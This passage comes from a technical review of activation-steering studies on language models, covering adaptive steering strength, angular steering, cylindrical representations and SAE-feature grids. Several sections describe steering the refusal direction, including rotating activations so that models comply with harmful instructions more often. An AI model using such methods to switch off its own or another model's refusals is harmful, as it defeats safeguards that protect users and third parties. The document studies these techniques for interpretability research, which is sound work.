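| Tuned | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Oracle | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Adaptive steering beat the tuned strength on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. On FineWeb, tuning a single strength raised the share of Chinese tokens by 16.2 percentage points, and adapting it to each token added another 3.1. On Wikipedia, adapting it added 1.0 point. The paper's headline figures, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, are relative changes on FineWeb. The method closed about 41% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on FineWeb, and 9% on Wikipedia. Even the oracle failed on some tokens, mainly in the middle of words, where no strength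 moved the output away from English.

The larger gain on FineWeb fits the idea that the position of a dip carries information that a strength tuned on other text lacks. But the advantage may not depend on basins. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the logits, with no layers in between that could form a basin. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens still rises to a peak and then falls, and the position of the peak depends on the context. Choosing the strength case by case should therefore help in that model too. Finlayson and colleagues compared their method only with fixed strengths and the oracle. Comparing it with other adaptive rules would show whether aiming for a dip works better than they do.

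The scoring is also lenient because it is based on one token, and any Chinese character counts as a success, whether or not it continues the sentence sensibly.

### Refusal from one steered token

The refusal experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions. The steering vector, called the refusal direction, was the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, taken at the token that ends the user's message. Finlayson and colleagues drew an expansion map for every token of a reply, with the refusal direction as the vertical axis and a random direction as the horizontal axis.

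When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", each token's activation lay in a basin, and many of the maps had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", many maps had the activation in a deep basin and a shallow basin toward compliance. The team then asked about the sky again and pushed only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later activations tended to lie in the refusal basins as well.

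Refusal steering normally applies a weaker push at every token of the request and the reply, so the success of a single stronger push is informative. The positions of the later activations add little information, because by then the model was continuing a refusal that had already begun.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, independently found the same kind of effect. They steered four models on five tasks for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering for a short span, even a single token, often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It worked even when the target behaviour appeared much later, as with the format of a final answer after long reasoning.

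In their explanation, which doesn't involve basins, later tokens attend to the altered activation much as they would to an extra word in the prompt, and whatever the model writes first also shapes what follows. Under simplifying assumptions, Zhu and Zhu prove that changing one token's activation can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. The sky reply could have turned into a refusal in this way, even if the basin had no effect. Varying the size of the push at that first token could help distinguish the two explanations. If basins matter, refusals should begin once the push crosses the barrier and may become less reliable when it overshoots.

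Refusal may also have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, so a single vector is adequate for producing refusals. But a map made with a different refusal direction might still have its basins in different places.

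### Natural and synthetic activations

Basins would reveal little about languages or refusal if the probe found them around any vector, so Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations, taken from random positions in ordinary documents, with three kinds of synthetic ones. "Norm-matched" vectors have random directions and realistic lengths. "Shuffled" vectors take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. "Gaussian" vectors are the closest imitation because they come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

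One comparison used norm growth, the length of the output divided by the length of the input. The layers lengthen natural activations moderately and points further round the circle much more. Natural activations thus lie in a zone of low growth, and many sit on a small local peak within it. Gaussian and shuffled vectors also fall in the zone, but most lack the peak, and at many layers these vectors get shorter. A vector gets shorter only if the layers add something that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in a space with so many dimensions.

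At the best layer in each model, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation had higher growth than a randomly chosen Gaussian one was 0.997 in OLMo, 0.983 in Llama and 0.965 in Qwen, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.69 at layer 16 of Qwen and close to 0.5 near the end of both Llama and Qwen.

The speed curves are more relevant to the language map. Over a single layer, they show similar dips around natural and synthetic vectors. After several layers, the curve on a circle through two natural activations has a barrier between them, while two synthetic activations share a single dip. In 128 new pairs of each kind, the height of the barrier separated natural from synthetic pairs with scores between 0.938 and 0.996 on the same scale. Gaussian vectors pass through the same layers and have the same mean and covariance, so neither the rescaling inside the model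 nor the shape of the probe is enough to create a barrier. This result agrees with Giglemiani and colleagues, who found no plateaus around synthetic activations in GPT-2.

The "error-correcting" in the paper's title is a stronger claim. It rests partly on an experiment in which the team inserted synthetic vectors into the models and followed them through later layers. The vectors' growth rates gradually approached those of natural activations, and in Llama a norm-matched vector moved almost at once into the zone of low growth. Error correction would produce this pattern, but it might also occur without any correction, because each layer adds its own output to the residual stream, which would make the sum look more ordinary whatever the starting vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer another possible explanation for activation plateaus, which is that natural activations lie near a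 lower-dimensional surface and the layers return small deviations to it without correcting individual features.

### Moving an activation and changing a basin

Most of the evidence about basins is observational, including the three-language map, the size of the English basin and the barriers between natural activations. The refusal and language-steering experiments are interventions, and Finlayson and colleagues take the language results as proof that basins play an active role in the model's computation. But in both experiments, they moved an activation and left the basins unchanged. A direct test would remove the barrier and check whether steering still works. Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiment suggests a way to do this, since freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. However, freezing them would also remove much else that the model needs to produce Chinese.

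To isolate the feed-forward blocks in several experiments, including the check of output scripts, Finlayson and colleagues deleted every token except the one being probed and the one that marks the beginning of the text. (Without that marker, some models give the remaining token an enormous activation.) The probed activation still held information from earlier words, gathered before the probe, but later layers could no longer attend to those words. The norm-growth curves looked similar with the context restored. The switch from English to Chinese may be less robust, because the surrounding English in a real document could push the later layers back toward English.

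The behaviours are also few and unusually clear-cut. Finlayson and colleagues chose languages with different scripts so that one token would be enough to identify the language the model was using, and a reply to a dangerous request usually either complies or refuses. Traits that come in degrees, such as formality or flattery, may have no barrier to cross. The team expects a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same word in slightly different contexts. These may lie along a continuous curved surface instead of in separate basins, so steering along a curved path could suit them better than steering in a straight line.

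## Maps drawn by angle

A map drawn by angle can cover every possible angle, because angles repeat after 360°, whereas steering coefficients have no upper limit, so the experimenter has to choose where to stop. Finlayson and colleagues rotated activations to measure how later layers respond. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate them to steer the model and plot its behaviour around the full circle.

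### Building the plane

Vu and Nguyen's main example is refusal. They ran 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the last token's activation just before the attention block and just before the feed-forward block in every layer. At each of these points, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions gives one candidate for the refusal direction. They kept the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and scaled it to length 1. This vector, b1, lies at 0° on the circle.

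The other direction, b2, comes from a principal component analysis of all the candidates. Vu and Nguyen take the first component, subtract the part along b1 and scale the rest to length 1. The candidates are estimates of the same direction at different depths, so b2 captures how the estimate shifts from layer to layer rather than a separate behaviour. Someone therefore has to read the replies to find out what the positions at 90° and 270° mean. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so 90° in one model could correspond to 270° in another.

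To steer an activation h to the angle θ, they compute

h' = h − p + |p| (b1 cos θ + b2 sin θ),

where p is the projection of h onto the plane. If p has coordinates (6, 8), its length is 10. Steering to 0° changes the coordinates to (10, 0), and steering to 180° changes them to (−10, 0). Everything outside the plane stays as it was.

Every activation ends up at the same angle wherever it started. No point on the circle therefore represents the unsteered model, as (0, 0) does on a coefficient grid, so Vu and Nguyen draw that model's score as a separate dashed line. They rotate the rescaled copy of the activation that each attention and feed-forward block takes as input. In most experiments they use an "adaptive" version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along b1.

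### Addition and ablation as turns

Vu and Nguyen argue that two common steering methods, ordinary addition and ablation, are special cases of rotation. Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. Both methods also change the activation's length, but the rescaling before the next block removes that change.

Suppose an activation has a component a along a unit vector d and a perpendicular part of length b. Adding αd makes the tangent of the angle between the activation and d equal to b/(a + α). If a = 3 and b = 4, the angle starts at 53°. Adding d reduces it to 45°, subtracting 3d increases it to 90°, as ablating d would, and subtracting 7d increases it to 135°. However large the coefficient, addition can only bring the angle close to 0° or 180°, so it never reaches the other half of the circle.

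These turns take place in the plane that contains both the activation and d, which is different for every activation. They are special cases of rotation, but not of the fixed-plane formula. Vu and Nguyen tuned both rotation and addition in each activation's own plane and got almost identical refusal results from the two methods in all six models, as expected from the geometry.

Rotating the activation through a full circle in its own plane damaged the text. Vu and Nguyen had the unsteered model score the steered replies for perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest perplexity on the circle was 62 in the activation's own plane and 16 in the fixed plane, compared with 15 without steering. They attribute the damage to interference from unrelated features, but the geometry may be enough to explain it. In a plane that contains the whole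 activation, a turn to 0° leaves only d, and a turn to 270° reverses everything else in the activation.

### Behaviour around the circle

The six models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama with 3 and 8 billion, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Vu and Nguyen steered each one to 36 angles, 10° apart, and collected replies to 104 harmful instructions that they had not used to build the plane. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and ran two classifiers that detect harmful content. They also used a larger model to sort the replies into four kinds: refusals, direct answers, answers after apparent reluctance, and replies that redirect the user to something harmless.

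Every model had an arc of angles where it mostly refused and a roughly opposite arc where it refused less and gave harmful replies more often. Both effects were strongest near the middle of the arc and weakened towards its edges. Steering affected Gemma least. In five of the models, as the angle moved away from the refusal arc, redirecting replies became more common first, then direct or reluctant answers.

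Vu and Nguyen also built planes for emotions and scored the replies with an emotion classifier. In the plane for sadness and happiness, the happiness score was low at 0°, rose gradually until 140°, and fell between 290° and 310°. A circle that passes through both low and high scores must cross between them at least twice, and here the fall was much more abrupt than the rise. A line from sad to happy would have shown only one of these crossings. In the other plane, the anger score was high up to 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, and was low from there to 180°.

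Steering mostly preserved scores on small tests of general ability, except for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, whose scores dropped between 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models wrote incoherent text over wide ranges of angles. Although the prompts were in English, this text contained scattered refusal phrases in other languages, mainly Chinese in Qwen's case. A search for English phrases would miss those refusals.

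As a control, Vu and Nguyen replaced one or both directions of the plane with random ones. When they kept b1 and randomized only the other direction, most models' outputs changed less, and less smoothly, around the circle. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen still responded strongly, and in the smaller Llama the refusal arc moved to different angles. With two random directions, steering had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. The outputs of the sixth, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, changed erratically, often because its text had become incoherent.

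The fully random control is a weak test because the formula preserves the length of p, the part of the activation that lies in the plane. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random plane contains only about 2% of an activation's length, so rotating p moves the activation very little. The refusal plane probably contains a larger share, in which case the two conditions differ in how far they move the activation as well as in which direction. A fairer control would move the activation equally far in a random plane.

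### An angle around an axis

Vu and Nguyen's angle measures how far an activation has turned towards a concept. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an angle to give position around a concept's direction, as longitude gives position around the Earth's axis. They want to explain why the same steering vector works on one prompt and fails on another.

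For a given prompt and concept, the axis is the vector from the prompt's activation to one that leads to a fluent reply expressing the concept. Gao and colleagues assume that this vector is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose directions may overlap. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of the other concepts' perpendicular parts span a two-dimensional "normal plane". The phase is the angle within this plane.

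An ordinary steering vector averages over many prompts, so it rarely points exactly along any one prompt's axis. The component off that axis has some phase in the normal plane. According to the hypothesis, this component helps bring out the concept when its phase falls in some sectors of the plane and hinders it in others.

The axis alone doesn't determine which sectors help. Suppose the axis is (2, 0), the sum of a contribution of (1, 1) and another of (1, −1), one from the target concept and the other from its competitor. A stray upward push strengthens whichever concept contributes (1, 1), but the axis is the same whether that concept is the target or the competitor.

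The perpendicular parts cancel in this example, as they do for any set of vectors that add up to the axis, so the cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires checking whether the phase affects the output.

### Sampling the cylinder

Gao and colleagues constructed a cylinder for each prompt by optimisation, since nobody can observe the concept directions directly. They started from the difference between the prompt's last-token activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. They then searched for steering vectors that make a chosen target text more probable and the model's original reply less probable. They repeated the search with 20 limits on the vector's length, from 0.1 to 2 times the length of the starting difference. The first principal component of the 20 resulting vectors gave the cylinder's axis, and the next two gave the normal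 plane.

At each position along the axis, they tried 30 phases and 5 distances from the axis, for 150 steering vectors per position. They measured the effect of each vector with the loss from the optimisation, which is low when the target text is probable and the original reply improbable. This needs no sampling, but it depends on one particular text, so a model that expressed the concept in other words could still have a high loss.

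In the main example, the concept was C/C++ syntax. The loss fell steadily along the axis at the best phase and rose overall at the worst. The good and bad sectors stayed in much the same places along the axis, and the concept appeared in the replies much earlier in the good sector. When the concept was HTML/CSS attributes, with the same prompt, the sector that resisted steering was narrower. In another case, both sectors produced the concept at first, but the resistant one lost it as steering grew stronger. In a further case, strong enough steering produced the concept at every phase.

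The phase mattered less than the position along the axis. In Gemma-2B, the average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 across phases. With a random axis and plane, those figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The optimised directions changed the loss more than random ones did, but something other than a cylinder could explain the sectors. Any smooth slope across a plane has a low side and a high side, so it would also produce two opposite sectors.

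Gao and colleagues also report that the three components account for about 95% of the variation among the optimised vectors. Much of this could come from the method, because every search for a prompt began along the same direction and the vectors differed widely in length.

Another experiment used ordinary steering vectors and varied both the steering strength and how much of the off-axis part was removed, testing every combination of 25 settings for each. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept, ignored it or was corrupted. When more of the off-axis part was left in, both the concept and corrupted text appeared at lower strengths. But removing the off-axis part also shortens the vector, and a shorter vector would need a higher strength to produce either effect even if the phase had no influence. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would separate the two explanations.

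### Averaging over prompts

If sectors differ between prompts, a map averaged over prompts may not resemble the map for any single prompt. Suppose one prompt switches behaviour at a coefficient of 1 and another at 3. Between those coefficients, the average map has a value of 0.5, although neither prompt is ever in an intermediate state. With more prompts, the average changes more gradually. The gradual edges of Vu and Nguyen's arcs could come from averaging prompts that each switch abruptly at a different angle.

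Prompts seem to switch at different strengths, even when their axes are similar. For pairs of prompts with the same target concept, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.034 between the similarity of the two axes and the difference between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. This fits the claim that the axis doesn't determine the sectors, though noise in the measured strengths would also weaken any correlation.

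On some prompts, steering even shifts the model's answers away from the intended behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 500 test questions per behaviour. Braun measured the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour against the one that doesn't. Steering lowered these log-odds on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. When half the questions move the wrong way, an average near zero would hide large shifts in both directions.

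Braun looked at the activations used to make the vectors and found that steering was less reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in many directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering direction. An experimenter can check both before drawing a map. These are correlations across behaviours in one model, so they don't prove that scattered directions cause unreliable steering.

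Braun also made the vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven kinds worked about equally well on average. The same behaviours were generally easy to steer with each kind, but the effects on individual questions were much less consistent, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Two average maps could therefore look alike even though different prompts responded in each. Showing the proportion of prompts that moved in each direction alongside the average would reveal this.

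### What the angle leaves out

A map drawn by angle assumes that a vector's length, or norm, matters little. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this assumption in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and directions for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (from two datasets).

They first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activations. Scaling every activation to length 1 changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. For sentiment in short film reviews, the accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with the direction alone and 53.4% with the length alone. The information that a linear classifier can use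 to detect these concepts is therefore in the direction.

Length still affected the text. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, and set the angle and the length independently:

y = β |x| (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v).

Here x is the original activation, s is the concept direction, and v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s. The target cosine γ sets the angle to the concept, and β multiplies the length. Varying γ and β gives a small steering map of angle against length. The first number in each cell is the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, as a multiple of the unsteered value. The second is the change in the concept score, in percentage points.

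| Target cosine (angle) | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (84°) | 1.10 / +2.0 | 1.10 / +1.6 | 1.11 / +1.2 | 1.12 / +0.8 |
| 0.3 (73°) | 1.76 / +6.5 | 1.71 / +6.0 | 1.69 / +6.2 | 1.69 / +6.0 |
| 0.5 (60°) | 9.82 / +6.7 | 7.98 / +6.7 | 6.88 / +7.1 | 6.21 / +7.3 |
| 0.7 (46°) | 262.5 / +2.3 | 151.8 / +3.5 | 107.2 / +3.9 | 83.5 / +4.8 |

The angle affects the concept score and perplexity much more than the length does. Most of the gain in the concept score occurs by 73°, where perplexity is up by about 70%, and turning further mainly ruins the model's predictions. At 46°, a stronger turn, lengthening the activation by 20% almost halves the perplexity, but it is still more than 80 times its normal value, too high for the model to be usable.

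Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the context alongside the concept. A simpler possibility is that a larger β only weakens the later layers' response to an unusual activation. Because of the rescaling, the next block adds the same output whatever β is, and that output rotates a longer residual stream less.

A coefficient is hard to interpret because the same push turns short activations further than long ones. A push perpendicular to an activation and half its length turns it by 27°. If the activation were half as long, the same push would turn it by 45°. In Gemma-2-9B, the length of the last prompt token's activation at the steered layer had a standard deviation of 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. One column of a coefficient map for Gemma may therefore mix a wide range of angles.

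Angle and length don't fully describe a steering change. In a small set of runs, Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and turned the rest of the activation by about 11° around the concept direction, similar to changing the phase on Gao and colleagues' cylinder. Perplexity rose by about 22%, while the concept score fell by around one percentage point or less. Perplexity rose more when they turned the activation towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot. They didn't try larger turns, so the result doesn't rule out the stronger effects on the concept that Gao and colleagues describe.

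Vu and Nguyen's circle varies the angle of each activation's projection p but keeps its length fixed, so it covers only a single ring in the plane. A change in behaviour that needed a longer or shorter projection would not appear at any angle.

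## Single features, joint features and random directions on one grid

When steering with a large coefficient changes a model's output, the cause may be the concept the vector is labeled with. Or the vector may matter only in combination with others, or a coefficient that large may damage the text in any direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen designed a grid to distinguish these explanations, with coefficients as columns and single SAE features, a sum of three features, and random directions as rows.

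### Rows, columns and prompts

Every feature direction and random direction has length 1. In the joint row, the three features share one coefficient. On a map with a separate coefficient for each feature, a single-feature row would contain the points (c, 0, 0) and the joint row the points (c, c, c). The grid therefore covers only a few lines of that larger map.

The models were the instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their activations differ greatly in length, so the coefficients mostly ran from −1000 to 1000 in Qwen, −400 to 400 in Gemma and −10 to 10 in Llama. Only the Llama SAE was trained on activations from an instruction-trained model. The Qwen and Gemma SAEs were trained on base models, so their features may fit the steered models less well.

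To choose features, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked each model 20 introspective questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and gave it 20 practical requests about subjects such as cooking and vehicle repair. The introspective answers had a narrow vocabulary. In Qwen, words such as "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning" each appeared in 25% to 35% of the introspective answers and in at most 0.2% of the practical ones. They ranked the SAE features by how much more active each was in answers with this vocabulary than in other answers, and kept the top 50. Most of the steering experiments used six prompts. Three were introspective, and the other three asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

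They recommend four steps for reading a grid:

1. Sweep one feature across the coefficients and check coherence in every cell.
2. Choose a few features with nearly perpendicular directions, and report the cosines between them and the length of their sum.
3. Sweep the joint set at positive and negative coefficients, on related and unrelated prompts.
4. Steer with random directions that distort the activations as much as the joint set does, and compare how often the text fails.

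The third step covers both signs because it is hard to predict where the damage will appear. Before the joint sweep in Llama, an effect was expected only at positive coefficients, but it appeared at both ends of the range.

### Two voices on one direction

One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was strongly active in answers that opened with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". To test the label, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 replies to each question at each of five coefficients, for a total of 96 replies per cell.

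| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Replies flagged by a loop detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Lexical diversity, relative to c = 0 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Lexically intact replies | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

At +500 the rate of disclaimers fell by more than half, which should not happen if the direction stood for disclaimers alone. The model instead wrote in a contemplative voice ("I ponder on the nature of thought"), and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Eight other introspective prompts gave the same pattern at lower rates, with disclaimers in 23% of replies at 0 and 2% at +500. They conclude that the label describes the feature at its ordinary strengths but not the effect of pushing the direction further.

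The last two rows of the table weaken this example. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were lexically intact, meaning they had no repeated five-word sequence and a reasonably varied vocabulary. Most of the others began in the contemplative voice and then repeated their own phrases. Repetition alone can lower the disclaimer rate, since a reply that repeats a few sentences has fewer chances to contain a disclaimer. The fall from 87.5% to 34.4% therefore reflects both a change of voice and a loss of content.

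Gemma provides a cleaner case. One of its features had a similar label, self-disclaimer plus comparison with humans. In 36 answers to the three introspective prompts, a coefficient of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Lexical diversity was 0.98 of its unsteered value, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The drop in disclaimers was expected from subtracting a disclaimer feature, but the collective voice was surprising, and 61% of the answers combined it with a disclaimer. At −100, the grid point nearest zero, 86.1% of answers already used the collective voice, so most of the increase happened within one grid step. A finer grid would be needed to show how sharp the transition is.

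Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a change from one coherent style to another a mode switch. With another Qwen feature, for humans and art, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose almost steadily, from 0% at −1000 to 50.0% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then slipped to 91.7% at +1000. With a Qwen feature for metaphysical questions, the share was 48.6% without steering, 51.4% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. At +1000, 88.9% of the outputs were word loops or jumbled tokens, so the drop is not a mode switch, although it looks like one on a graph.

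Steering too hard also usually produces a rise followed by a fall. Bas and Novak (2025) found this pattern for most of the 50 behaviours in their study, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. Calling a curve a mode switch therefore requires a reliable measure of coherence at the point where the behaviour changes.

### Repetition that a loop detector misses

The loop detector in the table flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row, or repeats one character 21 times in a row. It does not flag a text that repeats "I ponder on the nature of thought" ten times, because no word appears twice in a row.

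Lexical diversity, measured by the type-token ratio, does detect it. This ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which is 7/70 = 0.10 for the ponder text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide the average ratio in a cell by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts. When they steered Qwen with three features together at +500, the detector flagged none of the practical answers, but their diversity was 0.35 of the unsteered value and none was intact. At −1000, the detector flagged 30.6% of the outputs even though diversity was 0.95 of the unsteered value, so neither check can replace the other.

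Another common check is the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text, or its logarithm, the average negative log-probability per token. This detects nonsense, but repetition lowers it, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The contemplative cell at +500 scored 6.8 times the unsteered value, so a threshold would reject the whole cell, including the minority of replies that were fluent. A cell full of comma-separated single words scored only 1.3 times the unsteered value and would pass.

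Other papers have found the same problem. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model ten times as hard and got repetitive text whose perplexity had fallen from 60.5 to 19.6. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping text generated without steering.

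*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses stricter filters that limit how often single words, word pairs and four-word sequences may recur, which would catch the ponder text. *Model vs. User* (2026), which studied steering towards human values, measured repetitiveness directly. In Qwen, it rose from 0.09 to as much as 0.74 in the conditions where coherence collapsed, so the repetition is not unique to SAE features.

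The diversity measure also has a weakness, because the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that diversity comparisons are unreliable unless they account for length. If steering shortens the answers, they will look more varied than they are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also chose their threshold for intact text by inspection and have not checked it against human ratings.

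A border on a steering map may mark where the model starts repeating itself. A second map, showing lexical diversity over the same cells, would show whether diversity changes at the same border. In the Qwen sweep, disclaimers and diversity both fall between 0 and +500, so the borders coincide. In Gemma, the new voice appears while diversity stays almost unchanged.

### A fixed rule and fifty features

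To look for more mode switches, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen swept all 50 top-ranked Qwen features over five coefficients, with eight samples for each of the six prompts, or 12,000 outputs in total. They had pre-registered a decision rule by fixing it in their public code before they generated this text. Each feature had its own marker words, the nouns that appeared in at least three of the five answers where it was most active. A feature counted as a mode switch if, at some coefficient:

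- its marker words appeared in a share of outputs at least 30 percentage points below the highest share in the sweep;
- the loop detector flagged fewer than 10% of outputs;
- the average negative log-probability was less than twice its unsteered value.

The rule flagged one feature, the one that produced comma-separated words, and classed 11 as breakdown and the other 38 as steady or flat. The flagged feature's type-token ratio had dropped from 0.62 to 0.09. A minimum for that ratio excluded it, so the search found no further coherent switch.

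This doesn't show that mode switches are rare. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, because its marker words became more common at +500, reaching 97.9%, and its log-probability score was too high. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched more generally for any change in the nouns the model used. Reviewers rejected the ten strongest candidates as degenerate text, though their instructions were to reject by default. In the range where Qwen's style changes most, its text is usually already repetitive, which leaves few coherent switches to find. Gemma and Llama keep their normal diversity at some coefficients where their style has changed, so the same search would be more informative there, but nobody has run it.

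### The length of a joint push

Comparing one feature with three requires knowing how far each push moves the activation. The length formula for two vectors extends to three, with a cosine term for each pair. For vectors of length 1 with a shared coefficient c and pairwise cosines k12, k13 and k23, the length of the push is

|c| √(3 + 2(k12 + k13 + k23)).

The Qwen set consists of features for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The cosines are −0.018 between philosophy and disclaimer, 0.236 between philosophy and wonder, and 0.110 between disclaimer and wonder. These add up to 0.328, so the sum of the three unit directions has length √(3 + 2 × 0.328) = 1.91, compared with 1.73 if they were perpendicular and 3 if they were identical.

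At c = −500, the joint push therefore has length 956, close to the length of 1000 that a single-feature push has at c = −1000. A single-feature push at c = −500 has length 500, so any difference between the two pushes at that setting could come from length alone.

The measured distortion agrees with this calculation. At the last prompt token and during the reply, Qwen's activations have an average length of about 840. A perpendicular push of 1,000 should make an activation of that length 1.55 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64 to its original direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a cosine of 0.64 in all three cases, and activations were 1.57 times as long for the philosophy feature at −1000, 1.50 times for the joint set at −500, and 1.58 times for random directions at −1000.

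### Recipes without content

Qwen still wrote usable soup recipes, engine explanations and tyre instructions with a single feature at −500. With all three at −500, it kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, as in "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". The tyre instructions contained "Clamp Clamp (CCL)", and the engine explanation repeated "high-pressure". The loop detector flagged only 4.2% of the outputs in this cell, but the probability check detected the problem because the outputs' average negative log-probability was 4.4 times the unsteered value.

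Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that each feature supplies content, and that the model can use the other two when one is missing but has nothing left when all three are gone. They also suppressed the features in pairs at −500. Most pairs left the recipe and tyre answers readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation. By the formula above, the pairs' pushes were between 701 and 786 long, compared with 500 for one feature and 956 for three, so damage increased with both the length of the push and the number of features. The engine explanation also broke when any one feature was suppressed alone at −1000.

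To test whether any three features would do the same, they built five other triples with directions at similar angles. The summed directions had lengths from 1.89 to 1.93, so the same coefficient gave almost the same push. The features in these triples were active in practical answers but had no special connection with philosophical vocabulary. A detector flagged an output as containing placeholder text if it had at least two bracketed codes in capitals or any "Vc." followed by a number. It flagged 7 of 72 outputs from the original triple and none of the 360 from the other five.

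The uncertainty in such small counts calls for a Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n outputs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 7 of 72, this gives 4.8% to 18.7%. With no cases, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which is 1.1% for 0 of 360. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data with known rates to compare Wilson intervals with ordinary ones, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 samples and less often with fewer, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%.

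Both formulas assume independent outputs, but 12 answers to one prompt are likely to resemble each other. Four of the seven placeholder texts were recipes, two were tyre instructions, and one answered an introspective prompt. The other three prompts produced none. The standard error calculated from the six prompts' separate rates is about 5.5 percentage points instead of 3.5. None of the five control triples showed the pattern, but with so few triples the Wilson interval reaches 43%, so many other triples might behave like the original one.

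The control triples also did damage. The loop detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of their outputs, in every case more than for the original triple. The original triple therefore differs in the kind of damage it does. The detector for that kind seems to have been fitted to the original triple, since it matches "Vc." followed by a number, which is an oddity of the joint outputs. A different triple with its own characteristic nonsense would score zero on it.

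Because of how the triples were selected, the results may also reflect how active the features are in practical answers, rather than their connection to philosophy. The original features are much more active in introspective answers than in practical ones, so a recipe contains little of them to remove, and a coefficient of −500 pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. The control features are active in practical answers. Testing features that are inactive in recipes and unrelated to philosophy would show whether the low activity or the connection to philosophy matters.

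### Random directions of matched length

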